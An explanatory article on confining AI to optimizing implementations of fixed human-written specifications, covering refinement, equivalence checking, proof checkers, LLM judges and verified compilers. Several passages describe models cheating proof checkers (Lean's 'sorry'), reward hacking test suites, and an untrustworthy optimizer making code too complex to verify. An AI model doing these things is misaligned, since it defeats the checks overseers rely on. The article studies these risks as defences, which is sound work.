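# Restricting AI to optimizing the implementation of a fixed, human-written specification

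## What separates optimizing an implementation from changing its logic?

Restricting AI to optimizing the implementation of a fixed, human-written specification is a proposed way to keep people in charge of the software and hardware that AI systems build. People specify what a program or circuit must do, and the AI decides only how to do it. It may make the program faster, the circuit smaller or the code tidier. An automated check then rejects any result that doesn't meet the specification. Engineers have divided work with conventional tools this way for decades, in chip design and in compilers (programs that translate the code people write into instructions a processor can run). The amount of work done by machines has since grown enormously. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, observes that AI tools generate code faster than people can review it, so reading every line is no longer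 a realistic safeguard. Under the restriction, people would read the specification instead.

### The basic terms

A *specification* states what an artifact must do. For example, "given a name, find that person's number in a printed telephone directory" is a loose specification. An *implementation* is a particular way of carrying it out. One way is to read from the first page until you find the name. Another, called binary search, is to open the book in the middle, see which half the name must be in, and repeat with that half. For a million names, the first method can take a million steps, while the second takes about twenty.

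*Observable behaviour* is the part of an artifact's behaviour that the specification covers. In the directory task, this includes the number found but not the time taken or the pages touched. Two implementations are *functionally equivalent* if they show the same observable behaviour on every permitted input. Reading from the front works on any directory, but halving works only on an alphabetical one, so the two methods are equivalent only if the specification limits the task to alphabetical directories. Formal specifications state such limits explicitly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes a specification as the types of the inputs and outputs together with preconditions, which the input must meet, and postconditions, which the output must then meet.

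Many specifications leave some things open on purpose. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* (Chlipala, 2026) gives the example of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An SQL query describes which records the user wants, and unless the user asks for a particular order, the database engine may return them in any order. An engine that always returns them alphabetically therefore conforms. This relation is called *refinement*. An implementation refines a specification if the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation, even if the implementation does not show every behaviour allowed. The relation does not hold in reverse, since an engine that may return records in any order does not satisfy a request for alphabetical order.

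An AI optimizes an implementation when it replaces one conforming implementation with another that is better in some respect. It changes the logic when the replacement behaves in a way the specification rules out. This distinction is harder to apply than to state, even for a single line of arithmetic.

### The midpoint of two numbers

At every step, binary search needs the midpoint of two positions, low and high. The obvious formula is (low + high)/2, rounded down. Another is low + (high − low)/2, with the half rounded down. In ordinary algebra the two are equal, because low + high is the same as 2 × low + (high − low), and halving that gives low + (high − low)/2.

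Computers, however, usually store a whole number in a fixed amount of space. A 32-bit signed integer, the ordinary kind in many languages, runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. In Java, a sum above that range overflows and wraps round to the negative end. Suppose low is 2,000,000,000 and high is 2,100,000,000. Both fit, but their sum, 4,100,000,000, wraps to −194,967,296, which the first formula halves to −97,483,648. The second formula halves the difference, 100,000,000, and adds the resulting 50,000,000 to low. This gives the correct answer, 2,050,000,000, and no step leaves the range.

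*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports this fault in the binary search that Bloch wrote for Java's standard library. The fault had been there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The negative midpoint makes the program try to read a position that does not exist, and Java stops with an error.

The table shows whether replacing the first formula with the second is an optimization under each of four specifications, where 0 ≤ `low` ≤ `high`.

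| What the specification asks for | What the replacement amounts to |
|---|---|
| The midpoint, for whole numbers of any size | At most an optimization: the formulas are functionally equivalent |
| The midpoint, for 32-bit positions in lists of up to a billion entries | The same: no sum is large enough to overflow |
| The midpoint, for all 32-bit positions | A repair: the old formula violates the specification and the new one meets it |
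| Whatever the old Java code did, for all 32-bit positions | A change of logic: some inputs that used to give a negative number now give a positive one |

In C, the result of signed overflow is undefined, as Bloch noted in a later correction, so a program may do anything when it happens. The second formula therefore refines the first in C, because on large inputs it produces one particular behaviour out of all those the first allows. Replacing the second formula with the first would not be a refinement, and an AI that did so would have changed the logic.

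The second formula suits binary search because positions in a list are never negative. If a specification permits negative numbers, the same repair can introduce a fault. For example, with low at −2,000,000,000 and high at 2,000,000,000, the difference overflows, while the first formula correctly gives 0.

The two lines of code stay the same and only the specification varies, so no one can say whether an AI has changed a program's logic until someone names the specification. *Broken algorithm, or broken language?* (2006), a blogger's reply to Bloch, objected that the algorithm itself was not broken. That is true if "integer" means a mathematical integer, but not if it means a 32-bit one. Once someone has settled which meaning applies, SBV, a tool that automatically proves properties of programs, can detect the overflow in the first formula.

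A program can also be both an implementation and a specification. A C program is an implementation to the customer who asked for it, but a specification to the compiler that translates it. Chlipala therefore places specifications and programs on a single spectrum. He points out that experienced SQL users often tune their queries for speed, so the queries partly specify how to compute a result, even though SQL is meant for describing only what the result should be. Anyone who restricts an AI to implementation has to choose a point on that spectrum and keep it fixed.

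### Why the restriction might preserve oversight

The case for the restriction rests on four premises:

1. People understand the specification.
2. A check shows that the artifact conforms to it.
3. The specification covers everything the overseers care about.
4. The AI can alter neither the specification nor the checker.

If all four premises hold, the overseers can ignore how the artifact works, because it does nothing that matters to them beyond what they knowingly approved. The argument fails if any premise is missing, however strong the other three are.

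People may misunderstand the specification. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader expects 1, 2, 3, 4, while another expects 1, 3, 4, with every copy of the repeated number removed. A program can conform perfectly to a reading its user did not intend, and only the user can tell. Formal notation removes the ambiguity, but people can still misread it. Lahiri describes a two-line specification, written by the language model GPT-4, for finding the elements that two lists share. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats, but it did not require every shared element to appear in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

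A program can violate its specification even after someone has proved it correct. In his textbook *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a version of binary search correct and then tested it, but it contained the same overflow, which went unnoticed for two decades. His proof assumed that the midpoint line computes an average. That is true of ordinary numbers but can be false of 32-bit integers, because their sum can overflow, so the proof relied on a wrong model of the machine. The specification, the checker and the model of the machine make up a check's *trusted base*, and the check is reliable only if all three are right.

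The third premise, coverage, is the most demanding. A directory program that returns the right number and also sends a copy of every search to a stranger conforms to "given a name, find that person's number", because that specification doesn't cover network traffic. Chlipala proposes a severe test in which a company imagines that its biggest competitor gets to write any program that meets the specification. Chlipala's companion essay, *Rewrite all the code all the time*, describes a version in which a government hires two bitter rivals, one to write the specification and the other to write any program that satisfies it. Few everyday specifications would pass such a test. Still, coverage comes in degrees, and a partial specification gives a real guarantee about the part it covers. For example, a proof that a program never reads memory outside its own area is useful even if it guarantees nothing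 else.

An experiment by Bursuc and colleagues shows what it takes to keep an AI from changing the specification or bypassing the checker. They gave language models formal specifications in three languages built for proof and asked for both code and a proof that the code conforms, a task they call *vericoding*. The models returned text only for marked gaps in a file, and the researchers' software inserted that text into the original template, so the specification stayed unchanged. Before running the proof checker, the software searched the model's text for known ways to bypass it, such as Lean's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. Some searches targeted cheating strategies the researchers had caught models using during the experiments. The researchers also withheld the available unit tests (sample inputs with expected outputs), since a model that sees the tests can easily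 write code that passes them and does little else.

With these defences in place, the models of September 2025 succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The division of labour was thus already workable for small programs, but the defences covered only the fourth premise. When the researchers inspected a random sample of specifications that a model had translated from one language to another, a handful had trivial solutions, which even a perfectly guarded checker would have accepted. Some of these specifications had lost conditions in translation, and others came from human-written originals that were already incomplete.

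### Who has proposed it

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes the most ambitious version. It divides software development into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People write the specification, with AI assistance. AI may do the other three steps, but it may not write the proof checker. The scheme relies on proofs being quick and simple to check, even though finding one can mean searching an exponentially large number of candidates. The paper cites a checker for the proof language MetaMath that takes only 300 lines of Python, short enough for people to audit by hand. The AI that supplies the proofs could then be untrustworthy or even hostile, since a false proof would fail the check. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the rule to hardware, with chips that run only programs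 that come with a proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, broadly AI that matches people at most tasks). They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, there must be some way to violate a safety property that has no proof, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. At most, this argument shows why conformity needs proof. It applies only to properties already expressed in mathematics, and some are far harder to express than others. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials, but they treat "don't drive humanity extinct" as a complex requirement and set it aside for later.

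Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on a related plan since 2024. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the plan, which centers on a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only within agreed limits. AI helps experts write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, such as a power grid, and a specification, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm. Teams of people audit the model. AI then searches for a proof that the system stays within the bound, and a formally verified checker accepts or rejects the proof. Because this specification concerns events in the world, the model of the world becomes part of the trusted base, and an error in it undermines the guarantee, as Bentley's assumption of idealized integers did.

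The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected, so ARIA would focus on building tools for them to use. Dalrymple also argued that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to "reward hack" (score well on without doing the task) than a test suite, because a proof must cover every case, not just the ones tested. Ammann's current plan, *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, May 2026), moves £18 million from training specialized models to this toolkit and starts with cybersecurity. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and their surrounding assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. If so, easier proofs make the second premise less demanding, and the approach depends more on the first and third.

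Others describe the arrangement as a new kind of compiler. In *(Verifiable) AI is a Compiler*, Zhang (2025) says that a compiler must produce machine code that is faithful to the source program, and that compiling the same program twice must give equivalent results. A language model that turns an English request into code doesn't meet these requirements, because the same request can yield different programs and nothing guarantees that any of them is right. Zhang would therefore require a proof with each program. Chlipala also compares the model to a compiler, but welcomes a different program each time if the specification is tight enough and each program meets it. In the terms above, Chlipala requires only refinement of the specification, whereas Zhang wants equivalence between runs. Zhang leaves open whether people should write specifications in English or in mathematics, while Chlipala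 rejects English as too ambiguous for code that nobody will read.

### Where it can be observed

Four kinds of engineering already work under some version of the restriction. In compilers, the programmer's source code is the specification and the machine code is the implementation. In chip design, engineers describe what a circuit must do, and tools turn the description into a netlist (a list of logic gates and their connections) and then into a physical layout. Refactoring tools reorganize a program's code while preserving its behaviour, so the old program, including its bugs, is the specification for the new one. Most recently, AI systems have been used to rewrite GPU kernels, small programs that each perform one numerical operation on a graphics processor, to run faster than a reference version while giving the same results. In compilation and chip design, engineers can often prove that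 the implementation matches the specification. They usually check refactored code and GPU kernels with tests, which cover only some of the permitted inputs.

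## How can a machine check that the optimized version does the same thing?

A check for functional equivalence has to establish something about every permitted input. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, write the claim out in full. Programs P and Q are equivalent if

for every x in D, O(P(x)) = O(Q(x)).

D is the set of permitted inputs, and O picks out the observable behaviour, such as the value returned, any error raised and any file changed. Defining D and O also means fixing what outside libraries and services are assumed to do, and how long a program may run before it counts as stuck. Someone has to settle all of this before the check begins, because otherwise anyone could dismiss a difference afterwards by saying it didn't count.

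The available methods differ mainly in how much of "every x in D" they cover. From weakest to strongest:

| Method | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|
| Testing on samples | The two versions agree on the inputs someone ran |
| Bounded checking | They agree on all inputs, up to a fixed number of steps or loop rounds |
| Translation validation with a solver | One particular output of a compiler refines its source, usually within similar bounds |
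| Full equivalence checking | They agree on all inputs and, if the design has memory, on input sequences of any length |
| Machine-checked proof | As above, often for a whole family of sizes at once, with evidence that a small program can recheck |

### Testing on samples

A tester runs both versions on chosen inputs and compares the results. One mismatch proves that the versions differ, but matching results don't prove that they agree on untested inputs. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate that if the new version is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, k independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − ε)^k. For a fault that affects one input in 10,000, a thousand tests miss it about 90% of the time. Getting that below 5% takes roughly 30,000 tests. Engineers do better than random testing by trying extreme values and other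 inputs likely to expose faults, but this helps only with the kinds of fault they thought of.

Two programs can pass the same programming contest's tests and still behave differently. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) built part of the *EquiBench* benchmark from pairs of contest solutions, labelling a pair equivalent if the contest had accepted both programs. Kachroo and colleagues used a language model to look for inputs on which the paired programs would give different outputs, then ran the programs on those inputs. In the two groups that compare different algorithms, 216 of the 400 pairs labelled equivalent gave different outputs, so more than half of those labels were wrong. One accepted program checked how often each number occurred in a list but not which numbers they were. Given 0, 0, 2, 2, it returned 4, while the other program in the pair correctly returned 0.

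The same team examined 331 AI-written repairs to real software, all of which had passed the projects' tests. At least 94 (28.4%) behaved differently from the human repair on some input. Not all of these differences are faults, since the human repair may do things that the bug report didn't require. But if the human repair is taken as the specification, these AI repairs passed the tests without being equivalent to it.

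### Asking a solver about a circuit

Circuits without memory are the easiest place to do better, because their outputs depend only on their present inputs. The standard method has four steps:

1. Connect both circuits to the same inputs.
2. Join each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.
3. If there are several outputs, combine the XOR results with OR, so that a single wire carries 1 whenever anything differs.
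4. Ask a satisfiability solver whether any input makes that wire 1. Such a solver searches for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true.

If the solver finds an input for which the two circuits produce different outputs, an engineer can run it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are functionally equivalent.

Suppose an optimizer replaces (a AND b) OR (a AND c), which needs three gates, with a AND (b OR c), which needs two. With three inputs there are only eight cases:

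| a | b | c | (a AND b) OR (a AND c) | a AND (b OR c) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The XOR column is 0 in every row, so the replacement is safe. If the optimizer had produced a AND (b XOR c) instead, only the last of the eight rows would differ, and a tester who skipped that row would have missed the fault.

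A solver can reach the same conclusion without checking every row. Suppose the XOR is 1, so that one circuit gives 1 and the other 0. If the first gives 1, then a must be 1, because it is an input to both AND gates. With a at 1, the second circuit can give 0 only if b and c are both 0, but then the first gives 0 as well, which is a contradiction. If instead the second gives 1, then a is 1 and so is at least one of b and c. At least one AND gate in the first circuit therefore outputs 1, so the first circuit gives 1 too, which is again a contradiction. These two arguments cover all eight cases. Modern solvers do this on a large scale by setting a wire to a value and working out the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they record the combination of values that caused it so that they don't try it again.

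Checking a circuit of realistic size requires shortcuts like this. A circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. Solvers can be slow too. The standard kind provably needs exponentially many steps on some formulas, and multipliers are notoriously hard for solvers in practice.

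The method usually still works because an optimized circuit keeps much of the original's internal structure. The checker first runs both circuits on some random inputs and records each pair of internal wires that always agreed as a candidate match. Starting near the inputs, the solver tries to prove that each pair agrees on every input. The checker merges each proven pair into one wire, which simplifies everything downstream. If the solver finds an input on which a pair differs, the checker adds that input to the samples, which often rules out other false candidates.

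Two circuits that add 64-bit numbers in different ways may still both compute the carry into each binary position, as in addition on paper. The checker can show that the carries into the second position agree, use that to show that the carries into the third agree, and so on, which splits one enormous problem into about sixty small ones. This helps least when the two circuits share few internal signals, as with two multipliers built to different designs.

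### Circuits with memory and bounded checking

Most useful circuits also contain registers, which store values from one clock tick to the next. The same input can then produce different outputs at different times, so the checker has to compare the circuits over whole sequences of inputs. This is easy if the optimizer changed only the logic between the registers, because the checker can treat the stored values as extra inputs and the next values to be stored as extra outputs, then proceed as before.

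Checking equivalence gets harder when the optimizer changes what the registers hold. For example, one circuit might count 0, 1, 2, 3 and start again, storing the count as a binary number in two registers. Another might use four registers, numbered 0 to 3, and switch on exactly one at a time. Both send a signal on every fourth tick, but no register in one corresponds to a register in the other. To prove them equivalent, someone has to find a fact that links them, called an invariant. Here, the invariant is that the count in the first circuit equals the number of the register that is on in the second. The solver then checks that the invariant is true at the start, that each tick keeps it true, and that the outputs agree whenever it is true. Without it, the solver might report a difference that starts from a state the second circuit never reaches, such as two registers being on at once.

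Finding an invariant can be very difficult in a real design, and exhaustive search can't replace it because the number of possible states doubles with every register. A circuit with 1,000 registers has about 10^301 possible states. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) names this explosion of states as a main limit on formal methods and reports that simulation, the hardware version of testing, is still the dominant approach.

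*Bounded checking* is the usual compromise. The checker makes, say, 100 copies of each circuit, passes the stored values from each copy to the next, and uses a solver to determine whether the outputs can differ within 100 ticks of the start. If they can't, the circuits match for every input sequence of that length, which is far more than testing could cover, but later ticks remain unchecked. A fault that appears when a 32-bit counter wraps round, after more than four billion ticks, is beyond any practical bound.

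### Translation validation

For software, *translation validation* checks each result separately by comparing the code before a transformation with the code after it. The alternative is to prove that the optimizer never makes a mistake, which is a huge job and has to be revisited each time the optimizer changes. Translation validation doesn't depend on how the new code was produced, so it works equally well whether the optimizer is an old compiler full of bugs or a language model.

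The comparison is normally one of refinement, because source programs leave some behaviour undefined. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, state the rule for LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. For every input, one of three cases applies:

- If the old code does something with wholly undefined consequences, such as dividing by zero, the new code may do anything.
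- If the old code produces "poison", LLVM's marker for a meaningless value, the new code may produce any value but must not trigger wholly undefined behaviour.
- If the old code produces an ordinary value, the new code must produce the same value and must not trigger wholly undefined behaviour.

A validator such as Alive2, which LLVM developers use to check transformations, turns the original and optimized code into formulas and has a solver look for an input that makes the optimized code do something the original does not allow. The circuit method works the same way, except that the solver looks for an input that makes the two circuits' outputs differ.

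A solver-based validator of this kind also has limits. It unrolls loops a fixed number of times, can run out of time, and checks only one fixed integer width. An optimization that is correct at one width can be wrong at another. For example, replacing x × 16 × 16 with 0 is correct for 8-bit integers that wrap around, because every multiple of 256 wraps to 0, but wrong for 16-bit integers, where x = 1 should give 256.

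In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model starts from a single improvement to a few instructions and proposes a general rule, along with the conditions under which the rule holds. A formal validator then accepts the rule or sends it back, and a separate step estimates whether the new code is faster. The system produced acceptable general rules in 90 of 102 cases.

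### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can remove the bounds and cover integers of every width and loops of any length, because it uses a general argument instead of trying individual cases. The kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean is a small program that checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof. Such proofs used to take so much expert labour that few people wrote them for routine optimizations, but language models have greatly reduced that labour.

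Trivet, the system in Liao and colleagues' paper on Lean, divides the work between a conventional program and a language model. The program writes the theorem, splits it into cases and proves the routine ones. It leaves gaps where the proof depends on the particular optimization, and the model fills them in. The model may not alter the theorem or either version of the code, and it may not use placeholders or extra axioms. Meanwhile, the model looks for a counterexample, which the program turns into a formal proof that refinement fails. The Lean kernel makes the final check on either kind of proof.

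On 148 LLVM transformations, half of them deliberately invalid, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Sixty of these results cover integers of any width, which is outside Alive2's scope. Restricting the model by preparing the proof in this way also allowed 26 proofs that it failed to find unaided, and cut the average cost by 88%. The theorem's description of LLVM is still assumed to be correct.

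### When the answer is "unknown"

No checker can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. For any program P, we can build a program Q that runs P and then returns 1. Q is equivalent to R, a program that just returns 1, if and only if P eventually stops. So a checker that always gave the right answer in finite time could determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, including "computes the same thing as R". These limits also apply to language models, because they are algorithms.

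The theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A circuit has finitely many states, so a long enough search would always settle whether two circuits are equivalent, though in practice the search runs out of time and the user gets "unknown". The theorem also rules out only a single method that works for all programs. As Amrollahi and colleagues point out, a proof checker avoids the problem because it only has to check an argument that somebody else supplies, not decide whether two programs are equivalent.

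A sound checker therefore gives one of three answers: yes, no or unknown. The safe policy is to treat "unknown" as "no" and keep the old version. This preserves the guarantee but loses whatever speed or space the optimization would have saved, which can be considerable. Liao and colleagues' set includes 30 valid transformations without loops at fixed widths. Alive2 proved 20 of them and timed out on the other 10, so a user relying on Alive2 alone would have rejected a third of these valid transformations under this policy. Trivet proved all 30, so better provers can recover much of this loss. An optimizer can also help by splitting a large change into small steps that are easier to check, or by supplying the invariant.

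Rejecting unproven programs is a bigger problem when there is no old version to fall back on. Amrollahi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, to write programs for 189 formally specified tasks. Of the 142 programs that passed the tests, the model proved 29 correct. For the other 113, it found neither a proof nor a disproof, with up to 50 attempts at each. Rejecting those 113 would have left their tasks with no program.

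When the checker returns "unknown", developers could still accept the optimized version if it passes some tests. That may be reasonable for a video game, but the guarantee is then only as good as the tests. This is riskier if the optimizer is untrustworthy, because it can choose which changes avoid proof by making their code too complicated to verify.

### Language models as judges

A language model will give a verdict on any pair of programs, including pairs that a solver can't decide. The best models are very good at judging small edits. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) applied one to five mechanical changes to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable or swapping "and" for "or". Qwen3-235B judged equivalence correctly 99.69% of the time. Oza, Govil and colleagues had found in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* that simple changes sharply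 reduced models' accuracy, and this still held for the weaker models in SCRBench. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79% after one change to 61% after five. A model can also reach the right verdict without the right reason. Mistral-Small-24B scored 94.71% on equivalence but identified the change responsible for a difference only 54.44% of the time.

Models do worse when the two programs look less alike. The published version of EquiBench, by Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), tested 19 models on 2,400 pairs of programs. The best scores in the two hardest categories were 63.8% and 76.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier version describes a GPU example in which OpenAI's o3-mini correctly judged two programs equivalent, but gave the same answer after the researchers deleted an instruction that makes threads wait for one another. Without that instruction, some threads can read data before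 others have written it. EquiBench's scores on contest programs are less informative because so many of the labels are wrong, and a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on human-written contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. The model accepted 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs as equivalent on the easiest problems and 33.3% on the hardest. Across three runs of the same 900 comparisons, its answers were inconsistent in 18% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash also misjudged 24 of the 81 pairs that o4-mini repeatedly got wrong, though faulty labels may account for some of those. Asking several models may not fix the problem, because their mistakes overlap.

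In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 compare software patches by reading the code without running it. Requiring the model to state its premises and trace each test before answering raised its accuracy on 170 difficult pairs from 78.2% to 88.8%. On 200 patches sampled at random, it reached 93.0%. In one pair, both patches seemed to format a year identically, but the model traced the code and found that the project had its own function called "format", which would crash one of them. The study counts two patches as equivalent if they pass and fail the same tests, so even a model with a perfect score could miss differences that the tests don't cover.

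The best models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and probably make fewer mistakes. But a low error rate is a poor substitute for a proof when an AI can generate a great many candidate optimizations. If a judge wrongly accepts 5.5% of faulty candidates, and its errors are independent, it has a 68% chance of accepting at least one of 20. If the search also favours the fastest code, it may favour candidates that are fast because they skip necessary work. A sound proof checker has no such error rate, although its own code can contain bugs.

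Judges are useful as filters before a stronger check, as in Kachroo and colleagues' system. One model proposes inputs that might separate two programs, and two other instances, each shown only one of the programs, predict what it will do. Fixed rules compare the predictions, and the researchers then ran the real programs to check any difference. The system flagged 109 software repairs as different from the human version, and running the code confirmed the difference in 94 of them. Nobody has yet run the same audit on the repairs it did not flag, so its rate of missed differences is unknown. If the filter were placed before a prover, a missed difference would only waste computing time, since anything the filter let through would still need a proof, but a false alarm would discard a good optimization.

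## How well does the boundary hold in compilers?

A compiler has great freedom over how a program runs. It may delete code whose result is never used, replace a multiplication with a cheaper instruction, copy a function's body into the places that call it, or reorder instructions. After any of these changes, the compiled program's observable behaviour must still be something the language standard allows for the source program. CompCert, a C compiler built for safety-critical software, follows the C standard in defining observable behaviour as a program's input and output, its use of "volatile" variables (which something outside the program may read or change), and whether and how the program ends. This definition excludes running time and memory use.

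### An overflow check that disappears

This C function adds 100 to a score and is meant to return −1 if the sum is too large:

```c
int add_bonus(int score) {
    if (score + 100 < score)
        return -1;
    return score + 100;
}
```

The programmer expects a sum above 2,147,483,647 to wrap round to a negative number, which the second line would catch. But signed overflow in C is *undefined behaviour*, which means that the standard places no requirements on a program that does it. A compiler can therefore remove the check by the following reasoning:

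1. If the sum doesn't overflow, it is larger than `score`, so the condition is false.
2. If the sum does overflow, any outcome is acceptable, including the outcome of treating the condition as false.
3. The condition can therefore count as false every time, and the check is dead code.

Given a score of 2,147,483,600, an unoptimized build will typically return −1, while an optimized build will return −2,147,483,596. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) noted that GCC (the GNU project's compiler), LLVM and Intel's compiler all treated `(x+1)>x` as always true, even though they also computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. They also describe a case from Google's Native Client, which ran untrusted code inside a sandbox. After a routine code cleanup, one of the sandbox's safety checks shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which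 is undefined, and the compiler turned the check into an instruction that does nothing.

These are optimizations under the C standard, but the programmer sees them as changes of logic because they assumed that signed integers wrap. The programmer can write a check that can't itself overflow, such as `score > INT_MAX - 100`, or compile with `-fwrapv`, which makes signed overflow wrap and so replaces the specification with the one they assumed. Avoiding the problem by care alone is hard, because the 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that even several libraries written to make arithmetic safe performed undefined operations during their own checks. A compiler can therefore follow its specification exactly while its users misunderstand what the specification permits.

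### When compilers break the rule

Compilers also have outright bugs. Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a function so that it evaluated 1 > 255 as true. Even with optimization turned off, 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs still appeared.

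CompCert's developers wanted to rule out such bugs by proof. They used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that, for every source program S, if CompCert translates S into assembly code T without reporting an error, then T's behaviour "improves on one of the allowed observable behaviors of S". S can have several allowed behaviours because C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. "Improves on" means that T must match S up to the first undefined operation, if there is one, and may do anything afterwards. CompCert's own definition of C makes signed overflow wrap, so CompCert would have to preserve the check in `add_bonus`.

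The proof covers about 90% of CompCert's algorithms, including every optimization. It leaves out some early simplifications of the source code, as well as assembling and linking, the last steps in producing a runnable file. Csmith found six bugs in the unproved early stages that produced wrong code. It also exposed a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a 16-bit limit on one field of an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction with a value that didn't fit in the field, though the assembler caught the error. After fixes, Csmith found no wrong code in about six years of processor time, and CompCert had none of the optimization bugs that Yang and colleagues had found in every other compiler they tested. However, the code it generates runs about 10% slower than GCC's at GCC's first optimization level, and CompCert doesn't yet optimize loops.

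LLVM is far larger and changes constantly, so its developers check individual transformations with Alive2, the validator described in the previous section. Because Alive2 checks refinement, it would accept deleting the overflow check.

Alive2's developers found 47 new bugs when they ran it on LLVM's own unit tests. A study of memory operations using the same tool found 21, and a later extension that checks LLVM's translation into ARM machine code found 46. The work also led to eight corrections to the manual that defines LLVM's internal language. In those places the specification was wrong or unclear, and LLVM's developers had been writing optimizations based on it for years. By 2025, more than 1,300 changes to LLVM mentioned Alive2, so formal checking of small optimizations was already routine before language models began proposing them.

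### Letting a model propose the change

The most cautious way to use AI in a compiler is to let it choose among transformations the compiler already has. The MLGO project trained models to decide when LLVM should copy a function's body into its callers and which values it should keep in the processor's registers. The compiler's existing code carries out these decisions. A bad decision makes the compiled program slower or larger, but it can make the program's results wrong only if the existing code has a bug.

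DeepMind's AlphaDev, published in 2023, built short sorting routines one assembly instruction at a time. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for speed and for correct results on test inputs. For three elements, it found a routine of 17 instructions, one fewer than the human-written version. The old routine computed the smallest of three values, A, B and C, at a point where an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C. AlphaDev saved an instruction by computing only the smaller of A and B, which would be wrong wherever that condition didn't hold. LLVM's standard C++ library adopted the new routines, which DeepMind reported were up to 70% faster on short sequences and about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000 elements.

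Tests can completely verify a routine that only compares and moves three values, because it does the same thing for any inputs in the same relative order, and three values have just 13 possible orders, counting ties. Most code can't be tested exhaustively this way, so recent systems use a prover to check the model's output.

Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, built a system for a transformation that delays computing a function's argument until the function needs it. If a program assembles a long error message that it rarely prints, the delay saves work. If the function uses the argument often, the extra bookkeeping takes more work than the delay saves. An older optimizer called Wyvern uses hand-written rules to decide when to delay. Singh and colleagues trained a language model, Code LLaMA, on 2,307 functions that Wyvern had processed, some of which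 it had left unchanged. The model then rewrote new programs, Alive2 checked each rewrite, and the system returned any failure to the model with an error report. Nineteen programs failed at first, 17 of them only because of syntax errors. All 19 passed within nine attempts, and the researchers observed no changes to the logic in any accepted rewrite.

However, the optimized programs were much slower than Wyvern's, averaging 0.218 seconds compared with 0.110, and only 9.8% of them ran faster. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to a subset of slow programs, but the median also rose, from 0.033 to 0.058 seconds. Nothing in the design ensured that the rewrites Alive2 verified as correct would also improve performance. The paper reports no rewrites that Alive2 failed to decide. This is hard to interpret because Alive2 compares one function at a time, whereas delaying an argument changes both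 the function and the code that calls it.

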